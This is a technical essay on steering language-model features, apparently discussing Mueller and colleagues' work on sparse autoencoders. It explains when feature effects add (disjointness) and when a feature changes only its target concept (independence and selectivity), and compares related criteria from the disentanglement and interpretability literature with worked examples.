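Suppose a science feature raises the logit of positive sentiment by 1.5 and a past-tense feature lowers it by 0.5. If the features are disjoint, steering with both raises it by 1.0. Both features change a concept they were not meant to change, but someone who knows the separate effects can predict the combined one. With 100 features, they would measure 100 effects instead of testing 4,950 pairs. Predicting the effects of larger combinations requires a further assumption, because three features can interact even when every pair is additive.

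The steering procedure itself creates no interaction at the layer where it acts. Setting both features in the same list of feature values and decoding the list gives

$$\tilde h = h + (\alpha m_i - f_i)\,d_i + (\beta m_j - f_j)\,d_j ,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two steering strengths. The change is exactly the sum of the two separate changes, even if the directions $d_i$ and $d_j$ overlap. A linear probe at this layer would therefore always find additive effects. Interactions that a probe finds at the final layer must come from the nonlinear computations in between. Mueller and colleagues found very little interaction there, but this can't be taken for granted. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026), adding a term for each pair of features improved predictions of how combinations of steering features affect Llama-3.1 8B, a larger model from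 Meta.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate disjointness with a square diagram. The unsteered probability $p_0$ is at the top left, $p_i$ at the top right, $p_j$ at the bottom left and $p_{ij}$ at the bottom right. Horizontal arrows represent steering with feature $i$, and vertical arrows steering with feature $j$. They call the features disjoint if the diagram commutes, meaning that both routes from the top left to the bottom right give the same result.

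Taken literally, this requires less than the equation. A diagram commutes if the order of the steps doesn't matter, but effects can interact without depending on order. Suppose that feature $i$ alone raises a logit by 2, feature $j$ alone raises it by 1, and both together raise it by 5 in either order. The diagram commutes, but the interaction is $5 - (2 + 1) = 2$. Additivity also requires each pair of parallel arrows to represent the same change, so feature $i$ must add as much when feature $j$ is on as when it is off.

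### The scale on which effects add

Whether two interventions interact can depend on the scale of measurement. Xu and colleagues give an example from cell survival. If two knockouts act independently, the probability of surviving both is the product of the separate survival probabilities. With survival rates of 80 and 50 percent, 40 percent of the cells should survive both. The corresponding death rates are 20 and 50 percent, and adding them would predict 70 percent dead rather than 60. When the knockouts do not interact, deaths therefore need a different formula from survival, one that subtracts the overlap: $0.2 + 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$.

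Geneticists call such a formula a neutrality function. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* recommends choosing one under which most pairs of mutations do not interact, since an interaction is supposed to be unexpected. *The strength of genetic interactions scales weakly with mutational effects* uses a product for the growth rate of yeast. The product becomes a sum when growth is measured on a logarithmic scale.

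The same issue arises when steering a language model. Suppose a concept value has a probability of 0.5 and two interventions each add 2 to its log-odds. Either one alone raises the probability to 0.88. If the log-odds effects add, both together raise it to 0.98. Adding the two changes in probability, 0.38 each, would instead give 1.26, which is impossible.

Replacing probabilities with log-probabilities, as in the revised equation, doesn't solve this problem, because the equation then predicts a probability of $0.88^2/0.5$, or about 1.55. The log-probability equation works well only when all the probabilities are small, because a probability is then nearly equal to its odds. The table compares the predictions for two starting points, with each intervention again adding 2 to the log-odds.

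| Unsteered probability | After either intervention | After both, if log-odds changes add | Predicted by adding log-probability changes | Predicted by adding probability changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.55 | 1.26 |
| 0.001 | 0.0073 | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.014 |

In the first version, Mueller and colleagues avoid impossible predictions by measuring log-odds instead of the probabilities in their equation. They explain that an unbounded measure is more likely to be additive at very high and very low probabilities. Because the logit of a linear probe is a weighted sum, its changes add whenever the changes in the final-layer activation do. The reverse doesn't hold, because a probe measures only one direction, and two features could interact strongly in others.

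Someone who cares about probabilities can still use an additive result on the log-odds scale by adding the log-odds effects and converting the sum to a probability. But they can't assume that an intervention always changes the probability by the same amount. In the example, the second intervention adds 0.38 to the probability when used alone but only 0.10 after the first, so the two interact on the probability scale even though their log-odds effects are additive.

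Changing the scale can't remove every interaction. In a clear case of synthetic lethality, neither intervention has any effect alone but the two together have a large one, so adding their individual effects, both zero, gives the wrong prediction on any scale. Changing the scale also can't remove an interaction in which one feature reverses the effect of another. For instance, a feature might make sentiment more positive in ordinary text but less positive after someone turns up a sarcasm feature. Any scale that preserves the order of the probabilities will still show a rise in the first case and a fall in the second.

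### Other meanings of "disjoint"

Researchers also use "disjoint" and "non-overlapping" for conditions other than additive effects, such as two features writing in orthogonal directions. Even if the directions are orthogonal at one layer, later layers can combine the features so that their effects are not additive. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of two such directions in an activation, and a later neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. If both amounts start at 0, raising either one alone to 1 leaves the neuron's output at 0, but raising both to 1 makes its output 1.

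Disjointness can also describe circuits, the sets of network components that together carry out a task. Two circuits are disjoint if they share no components, but they can still influence the same output, since a later part of the model can combine their results. Mueller and colleagues therefore warn that two mechanisms aren't necessarily independent just because their subspaces or circuits don't overlap.

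A stricter condition is that two causes affect separate parts of the output. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, define this condition mathematically and relate it to additivity. They study a generator $g$, a function that produces an observation from several underlying factors $s_1, \dots, s_K$. In an image, each factor might describe one object, and the coordinates of the output would be the pixels. Two factors are independent of Type D, for "disjoint", if

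$$D_i g_s(u) \bullet D_j g_s(v) = 0$$

for every setting $s$ of the factors and all directions $u$ and $v$ in which factors $i$ and $j$ can change. Here $D_i g_s(u)$ is the rate at which the output changes when factor $i$ moves in direction $u$, and $\bullet$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Every entry of the product must be zero, so at any given setting no pixel may respond to both factors.

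This is stricter than requiring the two changes to be at right angles, which only requires the entries of the product to sum to zero. The changes $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ are at right angles, because $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, but each affects both coordinates. Matthes and colleagues call the right-angle condition Type O, and it identifies much less. Even for the most restricted class of generators they discuss under Type O, one can recover the true factors only up to a linear mixture and a shift, unless one makes further assumptions about their distribution.

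Additive effects correspond to another of their conditions, called Type H₂. It requires all the second derivatives of $g$ that combine factors $i$ and $j$ to be zero, so that changing one factor never alters the effect of the other. If this holds for all pairs, the generator is a sum of separate functions:

$$g(s) = g^{(1)}(s_1) + \dots + g^{(K)}(s_K) .$$

Type D implies Type H₂. If factor $i$ affects a pixel at some setting, factor $j$ has no effect on that pixel there or at nearby settings, so $i$ cannot alter $j$'s effect. The converse is false, since $g(s) = s_1 + s_2$ satisfies Type H₂ but violates Type D because both factors affect the same number. In images, a shadow, a reflection or a partly hidden object violates Type D because two objects influence the same pixel. These cases usually violate Type H₂ as well, but Type H₂ allows transparent objects if their colours add exactly. The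 higher-order criteria H₃, H₄ and so on apply the same requirement to higher derivatives and are progressively weaker. H₃, for example, allows an interaction term such as $s_1 s_2$, whose third derivatives are all zero. Matthes and colleagues consider these derivatives infeasible to compute in practice.

They mainly use these criteria to show when a learned model must recover the true factors. For Type D independence, they assume that the true and learned generators are smooth and locally invertible, and that the learned one can produce every observation that the true one can. They also assume that both have the same number of factors, that the factors in each satisfy Type D independence, and that no true factor splits into smaller parts acting on separate coordinates. The theorem states that, near any given setting, each learned factor is an invertible function of exactly one true factor,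 although the order may differ. Without the condition on splitting, a learned model could divide a true factor and combine its parts with those of another. A separate theorem extends the result from small neighbourhoods to the whole space under further conditions on its shape.

The theorem doesn't require the factors to be statistically independent. Science and positive sentiment could be strongly correlated in the training data, as long as every combination close to a possible one is also possible. A perfect correlation would violate this condition.

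Additivity alone isn't enough to distinguish the true factors from linear mixtures of them, because if the generator is linear, effects add for the true factors and for any linear mixture. The theorem for Type H₂ therefore also requires the generator to be nonlinear in a way that distinguishes each factor's second-order effect from all the other effects.

Type D can also serve as a training objective. Matthes and colleagues trained autoencoders on artificial data, adding a penalty when several factors influenced the same output coordinate. When the true factors shared few coordinates, the penalty reliably helped recover the factors. As the overlap grew, training more often got stuck in poor solutions.

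Applying Type D to a language model requires a choice of output coordinates, and text has no obvious equivalent of pixels. If the coordinates are the entries of an activation, the condition depends on which individual neurons each feature affects. If they are the logits of the concept probes, no two features can change the same logit. A science feature and a sentiment feature then couldn't both change the positive sentiment logit, though additivity would allow this as long as neither feature changed the size of the other's effect.

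## Independence and selectivity: when an intervention changes one concept only

Additive effects make steering predictable, but they don't stop a feature from changing other concepts. Ruling that out requires independence, though researchers also use that word for two other properties.

### Three meanings of independence

Two concepts are statistically independent in a collection of texts if knowing one gives no information about the other, so that $P(z_1, z_2) = P(z_1)\,P(z_2)$. In the grammar data, science and positive sentiment are independent until the researchers introduce a correlation.

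Independence can also be a property of mechanisms, the processes by which causes produce their effects. Mechanisms are independent if they neither influence nor give information about one another. Rainfall affects the wheat harvest, for example, and the harvest affects the price of bread. A new tax on bread changes how the price depends on the harvest, but it doesn't change how wheat responds to rain, and a farmer can't learn anything about that response from the tax rate.

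For steering, independence means being able to change one concept without changing the others. Independent mechanisms don't guarantee this. For example, more rain makes bread cheaper, even though rain affects the wheat harvest and the harvest affects bread prices through separate mechanisms.

Statistical dependence, on the other hand, doesn't rule it out. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2018), in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, describe a robot that learns from 3D-printed objects. If the printers can make certain shapes only in certain colours, shape and colour are correlated in the robot's data, but repainting a cube doesn't change its shape. In the causal model of Suter and colleagues, the factors $G_1, \dots, G_K$ behind an observation may share a cause, such as the printer, but none of them affects another:

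$$p\big(g_i \mid \mathrm{do}(G_j = g)\big) = p(g_i) .$$

The "do" means that someone sets factor $j$ from outside instead of observing it. Seeing that an object is red may raise the probability that it is a cube, but painting it red doesn't.

A test of an intervention can reject the correct direction when two concepts are correlated in the data. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a language with only two verb forms, the plural "walk" and the singular "goes", whose activations have one direction for grammatical number and another for the verb. After the number direction is deleted, all 0.88 bits of information about number remain, because the number can still be inferred from the verb. Removing that information would require deleting the verb too. The paper instead combines the number component of one activation with the verb component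 of another, chosen independently, which produces combinations such as "walks" that never occur in the data. In these recombined activations the verb no longer indicates the number, so deleting the number direction removes the information about number.

### The effect matrix and its two scores

Mueller and colleagues test independence for all their concepts at once by filling in a matrix. Each row is a steered feature, chosen for one concept value, and each column is a concept value that a probe measures at the final layer. The cell in row $i$ and column $j$ contains the change in value $j$ when they steer with the feature for value $i$, so the diagonal contains the intended effects.

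With eleven concept values, the matrix has 121 cells. Of the 110 off-diagonal cells, 22 pair two values of the same concept, such as news and science. The probabilities of the four domains add up to 1, so a feature that makes news more likely must make at least one other domain less likely. These effects are unavoidable, so the scores exclude them. The other 88 cells pair different concepts and should all be zero.

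Let $\delta_{ij}$ be the change in the log-probability of value $j$ when steering with feature $i$, and let $c(i)$ be the set of values that belong to the same concept as $i$. In the first version of the paper, the two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\notin c(i)} |\delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\delta_{ii}|}{\sum_{j\notin c(i)} |\delta_{ji}|} .$$

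The first version calls the two ratios steering selectivity and steering independence, and the revision calls them feature selectivity and concept independence. Feature selectivity divides the intended effect by the other effects in its row, and concept independence divides it by the other effects in its column. This made-up example has three concepts with one value each.

| Steered feature | Science | Positive | Past | Feature selectivity |
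|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Positive | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| Past | 0.3 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| **Concept independence** | 8.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | |

The positive-sentiment feature is the most selective of the three because it hardly changes anything except sentiment. But positive sentiment is the least independent concept, since the science and past-tense features both change it. A feature's row is therefore useful for deciding whether to steer with it, while a concept's column shows which features to avoid if that concept needs to stay fixed.

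### Reading the scores

A selectivity of 0.29, which is close to typical in the first version, means that the side effects add up to about 3.4 times the intended effect. A sentiment feature has eight off-target values, because the other three concepts have eight values between them. On average, each of these moves

$$\frac{1}{8 \times 0.29} \approx 0.43$$

times as much as the target. For a domain feature, with seven off-target values, the same score implies 0.49, and for a voice or tense feature, with nine, it implies 0.38. These are averages, so the feature could change one unrelated value a great deal or all of them moderately.

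Neither score has an upper limit. If the side effects add up to a tenth of the intended effect, the selectivity is 10. A score of 1 is far from perfect, because the side effects are then as large as the intended effect. Converting a selectivity $S$ to $S/(1+S)$ gives the target's share of all the measured change, which is easier to interpret because it lies between 0 and 1. For a selectivity of 0.29, the share is 22 percent.

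The scores also depend on how many concepts the researchers measure. Suppose they add a fifth concept with three values, and the sentiment feature moves each value 0.43 times as much as its target. Its selectivity falls from 0.29 to 0.21, although the feature hasn't changed. Measuring more concepts can't raise the score, so scores from studies with different lists of concepts aren't comparable. Multiplying each score by the number of off-target values helps, because the result compares the effect on the target with the average effect on an off-target value.

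A single feature can also distort the average over features. If ten features have a selectivity of 0.2 and one has 2.5, the mean is 0.41, about twice the score of a typical feature. Because the formulas use absolute values, a feature that makes its own concept less likely can score as well as one that makes it more likely. A feature with almost no effect on anything can also score well if its side effects are even smaller. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without the diagonal of the matrix, which shows the direction and size of each feature's effect on its own concept.

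The formulas use log-probabilities, while the heat maps in the paper show changes in the logit, and the two scales can give different results. Suppose that steering raises the probability of positive sentiment from one third to 0.95, lowers the probability of the past tense from 0.5 to 0.1, and changes no other concept. In log-probabilities, the intended effect is 1.05 and the side effects on past and present add up to 2.20, so the selectivity is 0.48. In log-odds, the intended effect is 3.64 and the side effects add up to 4.39, so the selectivity is 0.83. Log-probabilities can make a strong feature look less selective because the target's log-probability can't rise above zero, while an off-target value's log-probability can fall without limit.

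Concept independence also depends on how strongly each feature is steered, because a column combines the effects of different features. If effects grow in proportion to strength, steering twice as hard with the past-tense feature in the example leaves its selectivity at 1.1. But its effect on positive sentiment doubles to −5, which lowers the independence of positive sentiment from 0.5 to 0.31.

### Related criteria

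Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, also distinguish between rows and columns. They consider a generator $g$ that draws a shape from several latent variables, one of which is supposed to control size. The variable is restrictive if changing it alone changes nothing except size. It is consistent if size never changes while the variable stays fixed. Let $e$ be a function that recovers the true factors from an image, let $\setminus i$ mean all variables or factors except $i$, and let a prime mark a newly sampled value. The two conditions are then

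$$\text{restrictive:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e_{\setminus i}(g(z_i, z_{\setminus i})) - e_{\setminus i}(g(z_i', z_{\setminus i}))\big\rVert^2 = 0$$

$$\text{consistent:}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert e_{i}(g(z_i, z_{\setminus i})) - e_{i}(g(z_i, z_{\setminus i}'))\big\rVert^2 = 0$$

A single variable can meet either condition, restrictiveness or consistency, without meeting the other. For example, the size variable may affect only size while the colour variable also affects size. But Shu and colleagues prove that every variable is restrictive if and only if every variable is consistent. The effect matrix shows this, because if every row is zero off the diagonal, so is every column.

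This equivalence holds only if the zeros are exact and the matrix includes every variable. A sparse autoencoder has thousands of features, and Mueller and colleagues include only the ones they chose for their eleven concept values. A consistent feature would have to keep its concept fixed while all the other features varied. High concept independence is weaker evidence, because features outside the matrix could also change the concept.

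Suter and colleagues intervene in the opposite direction, by changing the concepts and measuring the feature. Let $\mu(g_i)$ be the feature's average value when someone sets factor $i$ to $g_i$, let $\mu(g_i, g')$ be its average when they also set all the other factors to $g'$, and let $\mu$ be its overall average. For one feature and one factor, the interventional robustness score is

$$\mathrm{IRS} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_{g_i}\big[\max_{g'} |\mu(g_i, g') - \mu(g_i)|\big]}{\max_{g} |\mu(g) - \mu|} ,$$

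where $g$ in the denominator is a setting of all the factors. The score is 1 if the other factors can't move the feature at all. Because it uses the largest change they can cause, it can uncover problems that averages hide. One feature in their experiments with image autoencoders followed the size of a shape closely. It was in the top 18 percent on a feature-importance score, a forerunner of the disentanglement score in DCI-ES, and in the top 33 percent on a score based on mutual information. In robustness, however, it was in the bottom 4 percent, because position and orientation also changed its value considerably. Applied to a sparse autoencoder, this score would test the encoder but not the decoder direction used in steering.

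For language models, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, built selectivity into the definition of a concept's direction. Their definition covers only concepts that are causally separable, which means, as *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, that every combination of their values is well defined. Tense and voice are separable because a sentence can be past and passive, past and active, and so on. In *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the definition requires that adding any positive amount $\alpha$ of the direction $v$ to a context's representation $\ell$ makes the concept more likely, and that for every separable concept $z$

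$$\Pr(z \mid \ell + \alpha v) = \Pr(z \mid \ell) .$$

This criterion requires zero side effects in every context and at every strength. Park and colleagues also propose an inner product that makes the directions of separable concepts orthogonal. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses it to build a matrix of concept pairs, where entries far from zero mean that two concepts remain associated. This matrix is symmetric, unlike an effect matrix, so it can't show that intervening on science changes sentiment but not the reverse.

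Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, test selectivity through a model's answers to factual questions. They take a feature's value from a text about Tokyo and insert it while the model processes a prompt about Paris. If the feature stands for the continent, the model should now complete "Paris is in the continent of" with "Asia". It should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the proportion of cases in which the intended answer changes to the new value, and the Iso score is the proportion in which the other answers stay the same, averaged over the other attributes. The final score is

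$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac12(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}) .$$

A feature that does nothing has a Cause score of 0 and an Iso score of 1. Replacing the entire activation, so that Paris becomes Tokyo in every respect, gives roughly the reverse. Both average near 0.5, so that is the baseline. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, reuses this task with Gemma-2-2B. Swapping whole activations to change the country scored around 50 percent or less, while a trained method that swaps only a subspace reached high accuracy in the middle layers.

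The Disentangle score lies between 0 and 1, and averaging over attributes keeps it from falling just because the researchers test more of them. The inserted values come from real inputs, whereas steering may use several times a feature's highest value. But the test only counts changes to the model's first choice, so a feature that made French less likely without changing that choice would get a perfect Iso score.

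*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) removes concepts instead of adding or swapping them. Its targeted probe perturbation test sets the features most relevant to one class of texts (usually 20 features) to zero and measures how the accuracy of the probes for all classes changes. The score is high if the probe for the chosen class gets much worse and the others don't. Turning up a few features may be enough to add a concept, but removing it requires finding every feature that carries it, so the test is sensitive to feature splitting. The probes read the autoencoder's output directly, without running the language model's later layers, so the test can't detect side effects that arise there. The classes are also alternatives within one dataset, so they resemble the pairs that Mueller and colleagues exclude more than pairs such as science and tense.

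Guerner and colleagues use their recombined activations to test the subspace for a concept against four criteria. Erasure requires that no information about the concept remains outside the subspace, and encapsulation requires that the subspace contains all of that information. Containment requires that the subspace contains nothing else, and stability requires that all other information is preserved outside it. Averaged over their concepts and models, the scores were 0.64 for erasure, 0.50 for encapsulation and 0.77 for containment, where 1 is ideal. Even their best linear method for removing a concept therefore left some of it behind and removed other information too.

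The criteria differ in which part of the effect matrix they test:

| Criterion | Intervention | Measurement | Part of the matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictiveness (Shu and colleagues) | Change one variable | All other factors | Row |
| Consistency (Shu and colleagues) | Change all other variables | One factor | Column |
| Interventional robustness (Suter and colleagues) | Change the other concepts | One feature's value | Row, with cause and effect reversed |
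| Concept direction (Park and colleagues) | Add the direction | All separable concepts | Row |
| Cause and Iso (Huang and colleagues) | Swap one feature's value | Answers about all attributes | Row, including the diagonal |
| Targeted probe perturbation (Karvonen and colleagues) | Set a group of features to zero | Probes for all classes | Rows and columns in one score |
| Containment and erasure (Guerner and colleagues) | Recombine parts of activations | Next-word probabilities | Row for containment, column for erasure |

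### When the model itself links two concepts

All these criteria count a change in a second concept as a fault, but the model may use one concept to infer the other. In the data of Huang and colleagues, a city's country determines its continent. If an intervention makes a model treat Paris as a Japanese city, the model should also place it in Asia, yet the Iso score counts this as a failure. Similarly, a model trained on many fantasy stories in the past tense may predict the past tense whenever it detects fantasy. Intervening on even a perfect fantasy feature would then change the tense, and this side effect would accurately reflect how the model works. Huang and colleagues accept that perfect scores may not be possible for a given model, and they treat evidence that two attributes can't be separated as a finding about how the model organises knowledge.

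If two concepts are logically linked, the test should exclude the pair. Park and colleagues' separability condition excludes "in Japan" and "in Europe", for example, because no city can be in both. But the grammar can combine any tense with any voice, sentiment and domain, so these concepts have no logical link, and only an association that the model has learned could justify side effects between them.

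If an intervention on one concept also changes another because the model has learned to associate them, that change still counts against independence. Independence describes an intervention's effects on a model, regardless of their cause. If a hospital's summaries of failed drug trials sound too positive, the hospital has the same problem whether the feature or the model's own inference causes it. The cause matters for the remedy, though, because a better feature may not help if the model itself links the concepts.

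Mueller and colleagues think the featurizers are a more likely cause of the side effects they found than the final-layer probes, because the probes are accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others. This is good evidence that the probes aren't faulty, but it doesn't rule out that the model represents science and sentiment separately and still uses one to predict the other.

We can test whether a side effect was avoidable by trying other interventions on the same model. If one of them changes science without changing sentiment, the side effect was avoidable. Huang and colleagues use this reasoning to compare methods on Llama2-7B, favouring those that separate attributes better, provided that they are faithful to the model. Faithfulness matters because an intervention can appear selective when two effects cancel. Suppose that the model's own inference raises the logit of positive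 sentiment by 1.5 whenever science goes up. A direction that combines science with just enough negative sentiment to cancel this increase would be good for steering but would be a misleading representation of science.

Editing the text instead of the activation avoids this problem. A researcher could turn a news sentence into a science sentence with the same sentiment and measure how far the positive-sentiment logit moves. The grammar can generate such pairs. For natural text, Guerner and colleagues used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. If the edit moved the sentiment logit by 0.2, and steering that produced the same change in science moved it by 1.5, the model's ordinary inference would explain only a small part of the side effect. The rest would come from the feature's direction or from steering far beyond the values that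 real texts produce.

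## Why disjointness and independence do not imply each other

Each row of the effect matrix comes from steering one feature, so the matrix doesn't show what happens when two features are steered together. A factorial experiment can measure this because it tests every combination of treatments. With two features, there are four conditions: steering neither, only the first, only the second, and both. Measuring a concept under all four gives the separate effect of each feature and the interaction between them.

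Xu and colleagues mention an example from economics, where people may pay more for two goods in a bundle than for the same goods separately. A printer and its ink, for instance, are worth little without each other. This means the price of a bundle can't be worked out from the two separate prices. Knowing only that a bundle costs exactly the sum of its parts also isn't enough to work out what each part costs.

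Steering works the same way. Independence requires each feature's separate effects on other concepts to be zero, and disjointness requires the interaction to be zero. Neither condition restricts the quantity in the other, so all four combinations are possible. The table shows the effects of steering feature 1 by an amount $a$ and feature 2 by $b$. Each cell gives the resulting changes in concept 1 and concept 2, first as a formula and then for $a = b = 2$.

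| | Disjoint | Not disjoint |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent** | $(a,\; b)$, or (2, 2) | $(a + ab,\; b)$, or (6, 2) |
| **Not independent** | $(a + 0.25b,\; 0.5a + b)$, or (2.5, 3) | $(a + 0.25b + ab,\; 0.5a + b)$, or (6.5, 3) |

The top left cell is the ideal case, in which each feature changes only its own concept and the two effects add. Mueller and colleagues contrast disjointness and independence in a figure, and its caption in the revised version says that independent features have "no commutative relationship". Taken literally, this would exclude the ideal case.

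### Orthogonal features that leak

The bottom left cell describes features that are perfectly additive but not selective. To see how this can happen, suppose that an activation has only two entries. Feature 1 writes along $(1, 0)$ and feature 2 along $(0, 1)$, so their directions are at right angles. Suppose also that everything after the steered layer is linear. The change in a concept's logit is then the dot product of the shift in the activation with a fixed vector, the concept's readout, which describes how strongly the logit responds to each entry. Let the two readouts be

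$$r_1 = (1,\; 0.25), \qquad r_2 = (0.5,\; 1).$$

| Steering | Shift in the activation | Change in concept 1 | Change in concept 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 by 2 | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Feature 2 by 2 | (0, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| Both by 2 | (2, 2) | 2.5 | 3 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the two rows above it, so the features do not interact. But feature 1 changes concept 2 half as much as it changes concept 1, and feature 2 changes concept 1 a quarter as much as it changes concept 2, so their selectivities are 2 and 4.

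The leak from feature 1 to concept 2 is $r_2 \cdot (2, 0)$, which depends on the angle between the direction feature 1 writes and the readout of concept 2. The angle between the two features' directions doesn't appear in the calculation, so making the features orthogonal can't guarantee a small leak.

Additive leaks also occur in real models. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted steering vectors for ten personality traits and found that the vectors for "nervous" and "careless" point in similar directions. They suspect that the model learned this from texts in which anxiety and inattention occur together. They also report that the side effects of such overlaps remain predictable in combinations of vectors, so the vectors would be close to disjoint without being independent.

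### Selective features that interact

In the top right cell, concept 1 changes by $a + ab$ and concept 2 by $b$. Steering either feature alone by 2 changes its own concept by 2 and leaves the other concept unchanged, so both features are perfectly selective. But steering both by 2 changes concept 1 by $2 + 2 \times 2 = 6$ instead of 2, an interaction of 4.

Feature 2 is selective only while feature 1 is off. When feature 1 is at 2, raising feature 2 from 0 to 2 changes concept 1 by 4. An independence test that always starts from the unsteered activation can't detect this. A standard factorial analysis would detect it, because it averages a treatment's effect over both settings of the other treatment. This average, called the main effect, is the separate effect plus half the interaction. For feature 2 and concept 1, it is $0 + 4/2 = 2$.

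A stricter kind of independence rules out such cases. Suppose feature 2 never changes concept 1, whatever the setting of feature 1. Then steering both features changes concept 1 as much as steering feature 1 alone, so the interaction is zero. If feature 1 likewise never changes concept 2, and neither feature ever changes any other concept, the two features are disjoint. This argument requires the features to have different target concepts. Two science features that never change any other concept can still interact, for instance if each alone raises the science logit by 2 but both together raise it by only 3.

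Data from Feng and colleagues illustrate why it matters which settings an experiment includes. They kept a vector for "outgoing" at a strength of 1, varied a vector for "compassionate" from −1 to 2, and had another language model score the answers from 0 to 100. Extraversion changed by at most 1.2 points, which the researchers regard as evidence of causal independence. It is good evidence that the compassion vector hardly changes extraversion, at least when the outgoing vector is on. But without a condition in which the outgoing vector is off, the experiment can't measure interaction. Their earlier test of single vectors provides an approximate substitute. The table shows the scores for compassion:

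| Strength of the compassion vector | Outgoing vector off | Outgoing vector at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 71.8 | 85.3 |
| 0 | 90.8 | 91.0 |
| 1 | 95.9 | 96.2 |
| 2 | 97.1 | 98.4 |

Turning compassion up to 1 adds 5.1 points without the outgoing vector and 5.2 with it, so the effects are almost exactly additive. Turning it down to −1 removes 19.0 points without the outgoing vector but only 5.7 with it. This difference suggests that the two vectors interact strongly when compassion is turned down, but it is not conclusive because the two columns come from separate experiments.

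### Selectivity can require directions that are not orthogonal

The leaks in the two-entry example are avoidable, but only with different directions. To be selective for concept 1, a direction must have a dot product of zero with the readout of concept 2. The direction $(1, -0.5)$ meets this condition, and $(-0.25, 1)$ does the same for concept 2:

$$r_2 \cdot (1, -0.5) = 0.5 - 0.5 = 0, \qquad r_1 \cdot (-0.25, 1) = -0.25 + 0.25 = 0.$$

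Each direction still changes its own concept, by 0.875 per unit of steering. The two are far from orthogonal, however. Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{1 \times (-0.25) + (-0.5) \times 1}{\sqrt{1.25}\,\sqrt{1.0625}} \approx -0.65 ,$$

which corresponds to an angle of about 131 degrees. With only two entries, every perfectly selective direction is a multiple of one of these, so no orthogonal pair can be selective for both concepts. A training method that forced the two features to be orthogonal would make at least one of them leak.

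Selective steering has a weaker effect on the target concept. Moving the activation one unit along $(1, 0)$ changes concept 1 by 1, but moving it one unit along the selective direction changes concept 1 by only 0.78. The closer the two readouts are, the less of a concept's readout remains after removing the part it shares with the other, and the farther the activation has to move to produce the same change.

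Park and colleagues prove the same condition for the final layer of a language model. A writing direction is selective in their sense only if it has a positive dot product with its own concept's readout and a zero dot product with the readout of every separable concept. The condition relates writing directions to readouts and doesn't require the writing directions to be orthogonal to one another.

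Training also leaves the angles at this layer undetermined. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation with a vector for that token. Applying an invertible matrix to the activations and the inverse of its transpose to the token vectors leaves every score unchanged but changes the angles. In the example, the matrix whose rows are the two readouts turns the selective directions into $(0.875, 0)$ and $(0, 0.875)$, which are orthogonal, and the original features into $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.25, 1)$, whose cosine is 0.65. This change of coordinates leaves the effects of steering the same but changes which features are orthogonal.

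There is one situation in which orthogonality does guarantee selectivity. If the model reads each concept along exactly the direction in which the feature writes it, the readouts of orthogonal features are orthogonal too, and the leaks are zero. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, build a theorem on this assumption. They write the activation as $X = DZ$, where $Z$ contains the strengths of the features and the columns of $D$ are their directions, and assume that the model recovers the strengths as

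$$\hat Z = D^\top X = D^\top D\, Z .$$

If the directions are orthogonal unit vectors, $D^\top D$ is the identity matrix and the model recovers every strength exactly. Otherwise, changing one feature also changes the recovered strengths of others. The theorem gives an upper bound on the average difference between the model's output after an intervention and the output of an idealised model that recovers the strengths perfectly. The bound rises with the average squared cosine between directions.

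The result supports making features more orthogonal, but only as far as its assumption holds. The encoder and decoder directions of a sparse autoencoder often differ a lot, and the directions that later layers read from may differ too. The theorem also compares the model with an idealised intervention, which may itself change several concepts. If strengthening the science feature in the idealised model made the text more positive, a model with a perfect score would show the same effect.

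A large autoencoder can't make the limit small either. With $n$ features in $m$ dimensions, the part of the limit that depends on the intervention contains the sum of the squared cosines between a feature and all the others, averaged over features. This average is at least $n/m - 1$, by a classical inequality that Miller and colleagues cite. Their autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B has 65,536 features, and the model's activations have 2,304 entries, so the average is at least 27. The actual interference may be far below the limit, but the theorem can't show that it is negligible.

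### What an additivity test detects

The linear decoder adds the two shifts exactly, so any interaction must come from the computation in later layers. Calculus shows which property of that computation matters. Let $F(h)$ be a concept's logit as a smooth function of the steered activation, and let $u$ and $v$ be the shifts produced by the two features. The separate effect of the first feature is

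$$F(h+u) - F(h) = \int_0^1 \nabla F(h + su)\cdot u \; ds ,$$

and the interaction is

$$F(h+u+v) - F(h+u) - F(h+v) + F(h) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 u^\top\, \nabla^2 F(h+su+tv)\; v \; ds\, dt .$$

The separate effect depends on the slope $\nabla F$, and the interaction depends on the curvature $\nabla^2 F$, which measures how the slope changes. If the response is linear, the curvature is zero everywhere, so the interaction is zero for all directions $u$ and $v$. The slope can still be large for every concept. A linear response therefore guarantees additivity but does not prevent leaks.

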